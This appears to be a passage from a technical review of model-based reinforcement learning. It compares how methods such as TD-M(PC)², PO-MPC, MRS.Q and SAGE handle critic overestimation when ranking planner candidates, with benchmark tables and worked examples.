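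The SAVE method uses tree search over discrete actions. The search treats the critic's estimate for each action as the result of one earlier visit, then averages in the returns from its simulations. If the critic's estimate is 10 and three simulations each return 3, the new value is $(10 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.75$. SAVE stores the values of all actions at the current state, including those it did not execute.

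The critic trains on the recorded transitions as usual, with an extra loss that compares its values for all the actions with the stored values. This loss first applies a softmax, which turns each set of values into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every value in a set doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss trains only the differences between actions in the same state, which determine their ranking. A squared-error loss on the values themselves worked less well in a test on one task.

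Hamrick and colleagues tested SAVE on simulated construction tasks, where an agent stacks blocks to connect or cover objects. An agent trained without the extra loss did far worse when they turned off the search, which suggests that its critic's values were poor. On two of the three tasks, searching more at test time than in training could also lower that agent's score. The agent trained with the extra loss scored higher on all three tasks.

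An agent that searches with ten simulations uses roughly ten times as many transitions as an agent without search. Hamrick and colleagues therefore trained agents without search for ten times as long, but these still did worse than SAVE.

All the experiments used a perfect simulator, so the labels contained no model error. But some states in the construction tasks offered tens of thousands of actions, and ten simulations can try at most ten of them. The stored value for each untried action was the critic's own earlier estimate.

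### Retraining robot critics in rounds

Real robots can't repeat a situation exactly or collect millions of steps, so researchers often retrain them in rounds. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mulligan* with a robot arm on three precise tasks: inserting a marker into a holder, threading a nut onto a peg and routing a cable through two clips. Their method, Mulligan, starts some practice episodes from positions where the robot has just failed and the rest from positions far from any it has tried.

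An operator supervised 50 practice episodes per round, or 100 for the cable task, and took over when the robot went wrong. The robot's policy learned only from the human-controlled parts of successful episodes, while a separate critic learned from all the data, including failures. From the third round onward, the critic chose among several action chunks sampled from the policy, so later critics trained partly on behaviour that earlier critics had selected.

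These are the success rates after five rounds, with 50 test episodes per entry. The baseline policy practised from random starting positions and used no critic.

| Task | Baseline | Mulligan, policy alone | Mulligan, critic chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| Nut | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Cable | 18% | 28% | 34% |

Most of the improvement came from better practice data for the policy. The critic's choices added 12, 2 and 6 points, each a small enough gain to be due to chance. On the cable task, which used the same 50 test positions in every round, using the critic gave one fewer success than the policy alone in round 3, two more in round 4 and three more in round 5.

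Simulated versions of a nut-placing task allowed thousands of test episodes. With the critic choosing among 32 chunks, success on the version with a narrow range of starting positions rose from 79.0% in round 0 to 93.5%, 95.3% and 96.4%. Again, the policy's own improvement accounts for nearly all of this. Comparing the reported averages with and without the critic gives its contribution in percentage points:

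| Round | Narrow range | Broad range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| 1 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

In round 0, the critic had trained only on human demonstrations, and its choices were worse than random draws from the policy. After it also trained on the robot's own attempts, its choices were no longer worse than random draws by round 1 on the narrow version and by round 2 on the broad one, but they were little better.

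Ankile and colleagues also trained critics for the final round using only successful human actions, keeping the policy and the candidates the same. Success fell by 1.1 points on the narrow version and by 0.8 points on the broad one, where the difference could be due to chance. This is a fairly direct test of adding trajectories to the critic's data, and the effect was small.

#### Predicting which critic will work

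Testing every retrained critic on a robot is slow, so Ankile and colleagues looked for checks they could run on recorded data. None reliably identified the best critic. One check tested whether the critic's highest score among 32 sampled actions predicted the success of the recorded episode. A critic can do well on this by recognising easy situations, even if it can't identify the best action in any of them. The robot had never executed the other candidate actions, so the researchers could not detect this failure from the recordings.

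Another check, fitted-Q evaluation, trains a new critic to estimate each policy's return from the recordings. Across 16 earlier marker policies, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with success on the robot. Within groups of similar policies, the correlations were −0.37, 0.43 and 1.00, the last from only four policies. Its estimates were also higher for the critic's choices than for the policy alone in several cases where robot tests found almost no difference.

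The fitted-Q estimates for the final nut critics all lay between 0.487 and 0.503. One critic ranked near the top on the first check and last on fitted-Q evaluation. Ankile and colleagues tested three of the candidates on the robot, and each succeeded in 36 of 50 episodes. They used the offline checks to spot critics that were getting worse and robot tests to measure performance.

### Each new critic changes the candidates

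Retraining corrects the critic on plans that the previous critic ranked highly. The new critic ranks different plans highly, and may be wrong about those. Suppose a critic overrates ten kinds of bad plan by different amounts, and the planner always picks the most overrated kind. If each round of retraining corrects only the kind the planner just tried, the planner will choose badly for ten rounds. If the critic is a neural network, one update may correct several kinds at once by generalising, but it can also introduce errors elsewhere.

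Stored targets go out of date for the same reason. Hamrick and colleagues warn that old search values could mislead an improved critic, although they saw no problem in practice. In BMPC, however, performance on Dog Run and Humanoid Run dropped considerably when Wang and colleagues refreshed the stored plans with new searches less often or not at all. Refreshing them more often than the default brought no significant gain.

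Chang and colleagues argue against imitating the planner at all, because its choices shift so much during training that imitating them could destabilise learning or add noise. BMPC's results show that imitation can still work, at least when the stored plans stay reasonably up to date.

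## Keeping candidates close to the critic's data

A designer can restrict which actions the critic scores, without changing the critic itself. If the restriction applies to the learned policy during training, it keeps actions unlike those in the data out of the critic's targets, and the planner can still search widely. The designer can also restrict the candidates during planning, which keeps unfamiliar plans out of the ranking but can exclude the best plan.

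### Pulling the learned policy towards the planner

TD-MPC2's critic goes wrong partly because its targets use the learned policy's next action, which the planner may never have tried. Lin and colleagues keep the target formula but train the policy to prefer actions like those the planner has taken. Their method, TD-M(PC)², trains the policy to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log \pi(a|s)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log \mu(a|s)]$$

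The first term favours actions that the critic scores highly, and the second rewards some randomness. The third term, $\beta \log \mu(a|s)$, is new. It penalises actions that past planners would rarely have taken, because $\mu$ is the behaviour policy of the replay buffer.

Computing $\mu$ exactly would require mixing all the past planners, so the agent instead stores the planner's final Gaussian distribution with each transition and uses the log-probability of the policy's action under that Gaussian. The log-probability falls by half the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the policy's action is 0.2 away from the planner's mean in one dimension, the penalty is $8\beta$ when the planner's standard deviation is 0.05, the smallest that TD-MPC2 allows, but only $0.08\beta$ when it is 0.5. The penalty therefore keeps the policy closest to the planner's mean where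 the planner had converged on an action.

In the six-state example, the planner always moves from B to Y, while the learned policy prefers X because the critic overrates it. A strong enough pull makes the policy choose Y as well. The planner then scores B at 4 instead of 10 and goes to A. The estimate of 10 for moving to X is still wrong, but the agent no longer uses it.

The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and, as Lin and colleagues note, adds no computation. They tested it on 14 tasks for a simulated humanoid with hands and on seven dog and humanoid tasks from DMControl, training for two million steps. The average score was more than double TD-MPC2's on the tasks with hands but only slightly higher on DMControl, with clear gains on three dog tasks and none on the humanoid ones.

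This pattern roughly follows the size of the original overestimation. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated the learned policy's return by 15% on a hopping robot with four action dimensions, 231% on a trotting dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61. The humanoid percentages are so high partly because the policy's actual return was low on those tasks.

Lin and colleagues also tried a weaker pull, $\beta = 0.05$, and a version trained only to imitate the planner, without the critic. All three versions scored about the same on the two tasks they were tested on, trotting with the dog and running with the humanoid. Lin and colleagues conclude that avoiding unfamiliar actions matters most when actions have many dimensions. The policy may also have little left to improve, since the planner already searches for better actions at every step.

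### How strong the pull should be

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, which first appeared in October 2025, treats TD-MPC2 and BMPC as opposite ends of one scale. Its method, PO-MPC, trains the learned policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_p\right)$$

where $\pi_p$ represents the planner's behaviour. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_p)$ over the policy's own actions, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives TD-MPC2's policy update, and a very large $\lambda$ gives pure imitation, as in BMPC.

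The best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose the planner takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the critic scores the rarer one 2 points higher. At $\lambda = 9$, the policy takes the rarer action 12% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$ it does so 45% of the time, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ almost always. (In practice, the agent rescales both terms, so these values of $\lambda$ don't carry over directly.)

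The loss in TD-M(PC)² approximates this. When $\alpha$ is much smaller than $\beta$, it combines the same KL penalty with an extra push towards less random actions. PO-MPC also trains a second critic that subtracts future KL penalties from its value estimates, and uses it only to improve the policy. The ordinary critic still scores the plans.

The table gives typical final scores after a million training steps, averaging the middle half of the results.

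| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 9$ | BMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven dog and humanoid tasks | 886 | 940 | 939 | 938 | 936 |
| 13 humanoid tasks with hands | 255 | 532 | 723 | 744 | 590 |
| Dog, trotting | 911 | 957 | 943 | 945 | 939 |
| Humanoid, running | 149 | 899 | 907 | 884 | 828 |
| Humanoid, walking among poles | 142 | 338 | 960 | 908 | 775 |
| Humanoid, balancing on a board | 66 | 69 | 363 | 690 | 87 |

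On the humanoid tasks with hands, an intermediate pull did best on average, though the uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap. Lin and colleagues found that the strength of the pull hardly mattered on two tasks, trotting and running, and the same was true in these results. It mattered a great deal for the poles and the board, so their finding probably doesn't generalise.

BMPC and PO-MPC differ in the kind of critic they train as well as in the strength of the pull. It is also unclear from the scores whether the critic ranked plans better, because the learned policy supplies both some of the planner's candidates and the actions in the critic's targets.

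All these methods have to learn partly from outdated planner distributions in the replay buffer. PO-MPC trains an intermediate network to imitate the stored distributions and pulls the policy towards that network instead of directly towards the distributions. This made the penalty smaller and steadier during training. Scores were about as good as with the stored distributions, and better on some tasks.

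The intermediate network can learn either to concentrate on one of the planner's common choices or to cover everything the planner tried. Broad coverage helped on a stair-climbing task, where exploration mattered, but hurt performance on the balancing task, which needs precision.

#### BOOM

BOOM, a related system, keeps TD-MPC2's policy update and adds an imitation term that gives more weight to recorded actions with high critic scores. For a batch of recorded states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$, with critic scores $Q_i$, the added term maximises

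$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i|s_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{Q_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/\lambda}}$$

This term uses the critic's scores only for actions the agent has taken. However, the weights can concentrate on a few records, leaving little to learn from the rest. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* suggests this may be why BOOM relies mainly on TD-MPC2's usual update.

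PO-MPC with $\lambda = 1$ had a higher average score than BOOM on each of the 14 tasks in a comparison by PO-MPC's developers, who used BOOM's published scores instead of running it themselves. The gap was largest on humanoid running (907 against 330) and negligible on humanoid walking (910 against 900).

### Constraining the planner instead

Constraining the planner can also narrow the gap between it and the learned policy. LOOP, an earlier system, does this by keeping the planner's search close to the policy. Lin and colleagues object that this inevitably limits exploration and slows learning. They point out that LOOP performs worse than the original TD-MPC, which has no such constraint. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the constraint.

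Keeping the planner close to the learned policy has the advantage of exposing the critic's error. In the six-state example, the planner would follow the policy from B to X and collect no reward, but this would give the critic the data to correct its estimate. Pulling the policy towards the planner avoids this bad episode but leaves the estimate uncorrected. However, a constrained planner can no longer find good actions far from what the policy would do, which is much of the reason for having a planner.

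### Ranking imitated actions

When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, no planner collects new data. A common approach is to train a model to imitate the recorded behaviour, sample several actions from it and use the critic to choose among them. The critic then mostly ranks actions similar to those in its data.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed an early version, BCQ, in the same 2018 paper that measured extrapolation error. BCQ samples actions from an imitation model trained on the dataset, lets a second network adjust each one slightly, and takes the one with the highest critic score. EMaQ, from 2021, removes the adjustment network. Both methods also use the imitation model to compute the critic's training targets, so the model's quality affects the critic as well as the candidates.

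Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first train an imitation model and freeze it, then train a critic without using the model. They use the two together only when the agent has to act. The experiments cover 30 goal-reaching tasks in six simulated environments.

The main critic uses IQL, a method that estimates the value of the better actions in the data without evaluating actions outside it. The table gives success rates for three ways of acting. The middle column shows results for a policy that imitates the data but also learns to favour actions the critic scores highly.

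| Environment | One imitated action | Policy trained with the critic | Critic ranks imitated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-Large | 25% | 31% | 34% |
| HumanoidMaze-Medium | 7% | 19% | 50% |
| AntSoccer-Arena | 15% | 78% | 93% |
| Cube-Double | 6% | 67% | 79% |
| Scene-Play | 31% | 64% | 71% |
| Puzzle-4x4 | 1% | 28% | 84% |
| Average | 14% | 48% | 68% |

These results somewhat overstate the benefit of ranking, because the experimenters chose the best of six pool sizes separately for each task, based on average success. In four of the 30 tasks the chosen size was 1, so the critic had nothing to rank.

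On Cube-Double, where a robot arm moves two cubes, taking a single imitated action at each step led to success in 7.2% of episodes. As a control, choosing at random from 32 such actions led to success in 6.7%, so drawing more actions did not improve success without the critic. The next table shows how pool size affected success with two critics on Cube-Double and with two sources of candidates on Puzzle-4x4. The transitive critic learns the value of long routes by combining shorter ones.

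| Pool size | Cube, IQL critic | Cube, transitive critic | Puzzle, imitated actions | Puzzle, actions from critic-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 19.5% | 32.0% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 26.1% | 64.4% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 18.7% | 75.6% | 64.9% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 11.7% | 78.2% | 68.9% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 11.2% | 76.4% | 66.2% |

Choosing between two actions at each step raised success on Cube-Double from 5.3% to 69.3%. As in the AntMaze tests of RAPiD, a small improvement repeated at every step changed the outcome of the episode. Adding more candidates eventually lowered success on Cube-Double. Lin, Shan and colleagues attribute such declines to unfamiliar actions that the critic overrates, which even an imitation model occasionally proposes. With 32 candidates, choosing with the IQL critic still worked far better than choosing at random,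 but the transitive critic had lost most of its advantage.

The Puzzle results suggest that most of the benefit comes from ranking, and less from keeping the imitation model separate from the critic. When the critic ranked actions from the policy it had helped train, success rose from 32.0% to as much as 71.6%. Ranking actions from the imitation model reached 78.2%, but the difference between 71.6% and 78.2% is no larger than the variation between training runs. With two or four candidates, the critic-trained policy gave better results, presumably because more of its proposals were good.

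Training a policy with a critic does move it away from the data, though. In a separate test on AntSoccer, Lin, Shan and colleagues marked out a region that should contain about 95% of an imitation model's actions. About 7% of the imitation model's actions fell outside it, compared with 17% and 31% for policies trained with two kinds of critic guidance. The critics tended to score actions outside the region higher. The researchers drew the region in a two-dimensional projection of the actions, so it is only a rough measure of familiarity.

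### Rejecting plans that cannot be executed

A diffusion planner starts with random noise and refines it into a whole trajectory of future states. Because it generates the states directly, a trajectory can contain a step that no action could produce, such as a jump through a wall. A critic trained only on real trajectories has no examples of impossible ones, so it may score the jump highly because it is a shortcut to the goal. The robot then executes the first action of the plan and runs into the wall.

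Wang and Tsuruoka (2026), in *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address distribution shift with a map of known walls. Their planner generates 30 trajectories, and a penalty lowers the critic's score for those that overlap a wall. They compared scores with and without the penalty on three Maze2D tasks, in which a point moves through a maze.

| Maze | Without penalty | With penalty |
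|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 158.5 | 159.3 |
| Medium | 175.4 | 176.9 |
| Large | 181.9 | 215.1 |

The penalty made a substantial difference only in the large maze, where generated plans are more likely to cross walls. In an example from that maze, the agent reached the goal even without the penalty but took detours and slid along the walls.

Most robots have no complete list of what is impossible. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, learn a check from the recorded data instead. Their method, SAGE, trains one network to turn states into vectors $z$ and another, $f$, to predict the next vector from the current one and an action. At each decision, it measures how far a plan's first $K$ steps depart from these predictions:

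$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left\| f(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1} \right\|_1$$

SAGE discards the 20% of plans with the largest $E$. It then chooses the remaining plan with the highest $J - 0.1E$, where $J$ is the critic's score. The main experiments use $K = 10$ and the same settings for every task.

The experimenters tested the measure by taking real trajectories and shuffling the actions within a short window, so that the actions no longer matched the states. The prediction error rose sharply inside the window. A randomly chosen altered step had a larger error than an unaltered one 94–99% of the time, depending on the type of task.

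They then added SAGE to DV, an existing diffusion planner that generates many trajectories and picks one with a critic. The plan generator and the critic stayed the same.

| Tasks | DV | DV with SAGE | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 82.9 | 84.4 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Kitchen | 81.8 | 85.6 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| AntMaze | 81.6 | 84.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |
| Maze2D | 161.6 | 163.1 | −0.5 to 3.5 |

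The gains are small but fairly consistent, and SAGE added only about 7% to planning time. The intervals reflect variation between 500 test episodes per task, so they may understate how much the results would vary with retrained networks.

A learned check of this kind can't fully distinguish impossible steps from unusual ones, because both are hard to predict from the data. Lu and colleagues found that discarding too many plans lowered performance, since some of those plans were valuable. A very large penalty also lowered performance, because it favoured predictable plans over plans that earned more reward. An accurate map of the walls avoids this problem because it rules out only plans that could never have worked.

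### Better candidates with the same selector

Improving the candidates can make the chosen plan worse if the selector stays the same. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in simulated driving. Their planner generates up to eight trajectories at a time. To measure the true quality of each, they copied the simulator's state and drove each trajectory from it for eight seconds.

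They compared two generators with the same selector, which chose trajectories on the basis of imitation and did not estimate future reward.

| | Original generator | Improved generator |
|---|---|---|
| Best available trajectory | 90.33 | 91.36 |
| Chosen trajectory | 89.82 | 89.64 |
| Candidate regret | 0.51 | 1.72 |

The best available trajectory improved by about a point, but regret grew by slightly more, so none of the improvement carried over to the chosen trajectory. This matters more than the drop in the chosen trajectory's quality, which was tiny (0.18 points, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.34), though it occurred with all five training seeds.

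With a further improved generator, the same selector chose the best trajectory 56.4% of the time and had a regret of 2.50. A new selector, trained alongside the generator and using information about collisions, road boundaries and the previous plan, chose the best trajectory 86.6% of the time and cut regret to 0.62. On one set of drives with reactive traffic, the driving score rose from 83.29 to 87.11.

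Pei and colleagues blame a mismatch between how the generator learns to propose trajectories and what the selector needs to compare them. The new trajectories may have differed from those the old selector was trained on, or they may have varied more in quality, so that each wrong choice hurt performance more. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a selector that works well on one pool of trajectories may not work well on a better pool.

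### How narrow the pool should be

A narrower source of candidates produces fewer actions that the critic overrates, but it may also produce fewer of the best ones. Suppose each draw from a wide source has a 5% chance of being excellent and a 1% chance of being a bad action that the critic scores above everything else. A narrow source cuts these chances to 2.5% and 0.1%. All other actions are mediocre, and the critic ranks them below the excellent ones. The planner picks an excellent action if the pool contains at least one and no overrated action. With chances $g$ and $b$ per draw, the probability of this is

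$$(1-b)^K - (1-b-g)^K$$

| Pool size $K$ | Wide source | Narrow source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 10% |
| 16 | 48% | 33% |
| 64 | 51% | 75% |
| 256 | 8% | 77% |

The wide source is better with a small pool, because overrated actions rarely appear and excellent ones are hard to find, but the narrow source is much better with a large pool. Success with the wide source rises and then falls as the pool grows, much as it did on Cube-Double. Restricting the candidates and limiting the pool size are therefore partly substitutes, and the best restriction depends on how many candidates the planner draws.

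Sampling more candidates doesn't help if the source never produces the best action. Lin, Shan and colleagues name this as the main limitation of ranking imitated actions. Choosing again at every step makes the limitation less severe, because the critic can combine good actions from different recorded episodes. On Cube-Double, this raised success from about 7% to 77% without any new kinds of action. But if a task requires an action missing from the recordings, an imitation model is unlikely to propose it.

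Candidates close to the critic's data can be poor, like the recorded actions in *CriticJEPA*, and a critic can still misrank them badly, as happened with MolmoAct2.

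## Using pessimistic value estimates

Pessimism leaves unfamiliar plans in the pool but lowers their scores. It can repair a ranking only if it lowers unfamiliar candidates more than familiar ones, because subtracting 5 from every critic estimate leaves the same candidate on top. (Plans that end the episode are an exception. They have no later value to lower, so an equal cut makes them look relatively better.)

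A planner therefore needs a way to detect which candidates are unlike the training data. The usual signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of critics trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their estimates are similar near the data but often differ away from it.

### Three candidates and five critics

In this made-up pool, five critics score three candidates. The spread is the standard deviation of a candidate's five scores.

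| Candidate | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 8, 8, 7, 8, 9 | 8.0 | 7 | 7.4 | 8 |
| B, unfamiliar | 16, 6, 13, 5, 10 | 10.0 | 5 | 5.9 | 3 |
| C, unfamiliar | 10, 11, 10, 10, 6 | 9.4 | 6 | 7.7 | 9 |

Ranking by the mean selects B, which is worth 3, while a random pick would average 6.7. Both pessimistic scores avoid B. The minimum selects A, because a single low estimate is enough to rule out C, while the mean minus the spread selects C, the best candidate. Subtracting twice the spread would select A again, with a score of 6.7 against 5.9 for C.

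The two kinds of score are closely related. If a candidate's scores are independent and normally distributed, the minimum of $N$ critics is on average $\kappa_N$ standard deviations below the mean, where $\kappa_N$ is the same factor that gave the winner's lead in best-of-K selection. It is 0.56 for two critics, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so each added critic makes the minimum more pessimistic, but by a smaller amount. With two critics, the minimum always equals the mean minus half the gap between their scores.

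An agent can use pessimistic estimates when it scores plans, when it computes training targets, or both. In plan scoring, they immediately change which candidate the agent chooses, as the Bellman-error penalty did for the Atari agents. In training targets, they keep some overestimates from spreading through bootstrapping. TD-MPC2's targets are already mildly pessimistic because they use the lower estimate from a random pair of its five critics, but it averages estimates when it scores plans.

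### Conservative and implicit Q-learning

Two older methods for learning from fixed datasets don't need an ensemble to measure uncertainty. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, adds a term to the critic's usual loss that pushes down high values and pushes up the values of recorded actions:

$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The downward push on each action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Suppose a state has one recorded action valued at 5 and two unrecorded ones valued at 5 and 8. The action valued at 8 receives 91% of the downward push, and the other two receive 4.5% each. The recorded action also receives the whole upward push, so its value rises overall.

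This term penalises actions for being missing from the data, whether or not their values are wrong. It also doesn't indicate which of two unrecorded actions is better. In 2021, An, Moon and colleagues found that training a large enough ensemble of critics and using their lowest value estimate substantially outperformed earlier methods on many D4RL tasks. This sometimes took hundreds of critics, but training them to differ more cut the number to about a tenth.

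Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from 2021, does not evaluate unrecorded actions during training. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions. With its parameter $\tau$ at 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when the recorded action is worth more than $V(s)$ as when it is worth less. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the fitted $V(s)$ is 9, because $0.9 \times (10 - 9) = 0.1 \times (9 - 0)$. An ordinary average would give 5. The critic's target is then $r + \gamma V(s')$, which can be computed without evaluating any unrecorded action.

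IQL keeps extrapolated values out of the training targets, but it doesn't lower the scores of unfamiliar candidates during planning. In tests by Lin, Shan and colleagues, for example, an IQL critic's choices on the cube task got worse once the pool held more than four candidates.

### The minimum over ten critics

Adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q had caused overestimation and lowered most of its scores. Chang and colleagues responded with MRS.Q, which keeps the planner and trains ten critics instead of two. It uses the minimum of all ten wherever it evaluates the learned policy's action. The training target, shown here for one step, is

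$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,10} Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

and the score of a three-step plan is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{2} \gamma^h R(z_h,a_h) + \gamma^3 \min_{i=1,\dots,10} Q_i(z_3,\pi(z_3))$$

The second formula makes the planner less likely to choose a plan with lower predicted rewards because the value estimate at its end is inflated. This limits the overestimation that results from the mismatch between the learned policy and the planner. It does not remove the mismatch, because the critics still estimate the learned policy's value.

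MRS.Q also drops MR.Q's random exploration noise, since the planner's choices already vary a lot. It normalises the model's internal states and puts more weight on predicting when an episode will end. All other settings come from MR.Q or TD-MPC2 and stay the same for every task.

#### Which part of the change matters

The table shows how each change to MRS.Q affected its average score. As before, Gym scores are relative to the older algorithm TD3, and the others are returns divided by 1,000.

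| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DMControl | HumanoidBench, without hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two critics | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Five critics | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Twenty critics | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Ten critics, minimum of a random pair | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Ten critics, average when scoring plans | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

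Most of the benefit on Gym comes from the pessimism rather than from having more networks. Keeping ten critics but using only a random pair lost 0.49, compared with 0.63 when only two were trained.

The last row comes closest to testing ranking, because the training targets stay pessimistic and only the plan scores change. Its Gym figure is uncertain because the summary gives a loss of 0.33, but the individual scores for the five tasks imply 0.72. On the task where a humanoid with hands has to run, averaging cut the return from 783 to 142. However, the agents trained with these plan scores from the start, so the change also affected their data. Chang and colleagues did not compare the critics' rankings on a fixed set of candidate plans.

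The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the returns for six of them, chosen to show effects in both directions:

| Task | 2 critics | 5 critics | 10 critics | 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker (Gym) | 1,028 | 3,561 | 5,699 | 5,917 |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 30 | 243 | 783 | 823 |
| Humanoid, standing (DMControl) | 464 | 814 | 915 | 915 |
| Acrobot, swinging up (DMControl) | 604 | 516 | 468 | 304 |
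| Hopper, hopping (DMControl) | 379 | 362 | 267 | 149 |
| Pendulum, swinging up (DMControl) | 829 | 605 | 577 | 424 |

More pessimism improved results on the first three tasks and worsened them on the last three. On the pendulum, some runs with twenty critics failed completely while others did well, so that average is very uncertain. To succeed on this task, an agent has to discover a swinging motion that earns no reward at first. A strong penalty on unfamiliar plans could plausibly prevent that discovery, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

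#### Comparison with imitating the planner

TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM address the same mismatch by training the policy to resemble the planner. Chang and colleagues ran all three and TD-MPC2 for a million steps on each task. They also had TD-MPC2 use the minimum of ten critics' value estimates.

| Agent | Gym | DMControl | HumanoidBench, without hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
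| MR.Q, no planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-MPC2, minimum of ten | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

Pessimism clearly improved planning in MR.Q, raising the score on all four benchmarks compared with MR.Q plus a planner. It is less clear whether planning was then worthwhile. MRS.Q did much better than MR.Q without planning on both sets of humanoid tasks, but its lead on Gym is small enough to be due to chance. On DMControl it scored 0.81, below MR.Q without planning at 0.84 and BMPC at 0.86. Planning also takes far more computation. A million steps on one task took 10 hours with MR.Q and 53 with MRS.Q. The extra critics account for only a small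 part of the increase, since MR.Q with ten critics and no planner took 16 hours.

Chang and colleagues cite MRS.Q's higher scores to support their argument that the planner's choices change too quickly to imitate well. But MRS.Q is built on MR.Q, while the three agents that imitate the planner are based on TD-MPC2. On Gym, MR.Q already scored far higher than all three without a planner.

Applying each remedy to TD-MPC2 is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. On Gym, all three imitating agents scored higher than TD-MPC2 with the minimum of ten value estimates, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. BMPC did clearly better than the minimum on DMControl, as did TD-M(PC)² on humanoids with hands. The minimum scored higher than all three only on humanoids without hands. These figures do not show that pessimism is generally better than imitation, or that a moving target makes imitation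 unworkable. The imitating agents, particularly BMPC, also differ from TD-MPC2 in ways other than the remedy.

The Gym scores are especially weak evidence against imitation. In four of the five tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, and Chang and colleagues had to modify the three imitating agents to predict this. BMPC's return was close to MRS.Q's on HalfCheetah, the one task that never ends early (14,319 against 14,649), but far lower on Hopper (32 against 3,248).

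### Pessimism only where no new data will arrive

An agent can also combine the two remedies. *EfficientTDMPC* builds on BMPC, which trains its policy to imitate the planner and regularly replaces old plans in the buffer with new ones. The agent never executes these replacement plans, so it collects no data that could show that their values were overestimated. *EfficientTDMPC* therefore penalises uncertainty only in the searches that produce them.

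The agent has four models for predicting the next state and two critics. Each combination gives a separate estimate of a plan's return, eight in all. With $\bar Q$ as their mean and $\sigma$ as their standard deviation, the planner maximises

$$\bar Q - \beta\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}}$$

The default $\beta = 10$ therefore subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations, while taking the minimum over ten independent critics subtracts roughly 1.5. The comparison is approximate because the eight estimates share models and critics, and their spread also includes the effect of differences in the predicted next state.

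In tests on eight tasks, the penalty improved walking, sitting and moving among poles for a humanoid with hands. It didn't improve the humanoid's crawling or performance on any of the four DMControl tasks. Only the three tasks that benefited can end early. On the walking task, $\beta = 10$ worked best of the five values tried, and $\beta = 30$ was still better than no penalty. The earlier thesis version of *EfficientTDMPC* found that large penalties made a simulated dog run worse.

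Overestimation could do more harm in tasks that can end early. A robot that falls in such a task loses all its later reward, whereas in a task that continues it can get up and try again. The pattern has exceptions. MRS.Q did far better with ten critics than with two at standing with the DMControl humanoid, a task that can't end early. *EfficientTDMPC* applies the penalty only to tasks that can end early, a rule nobody has yet tested on other benchmarks.

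Also applying the penalty when choosing the robot's actions did not improve results on four humanoid tasks. This may be because executing an overrated plan produces data that correct the error. The thesis uses this argument to justify searching harder when acting than when replacing old plans. In MRS.Q, however, pessimism while acting helped considerably. The results may differ because EfficientTDMPC already averages its eight estimates when it acts, which removes some of the errors a planner could exploit.

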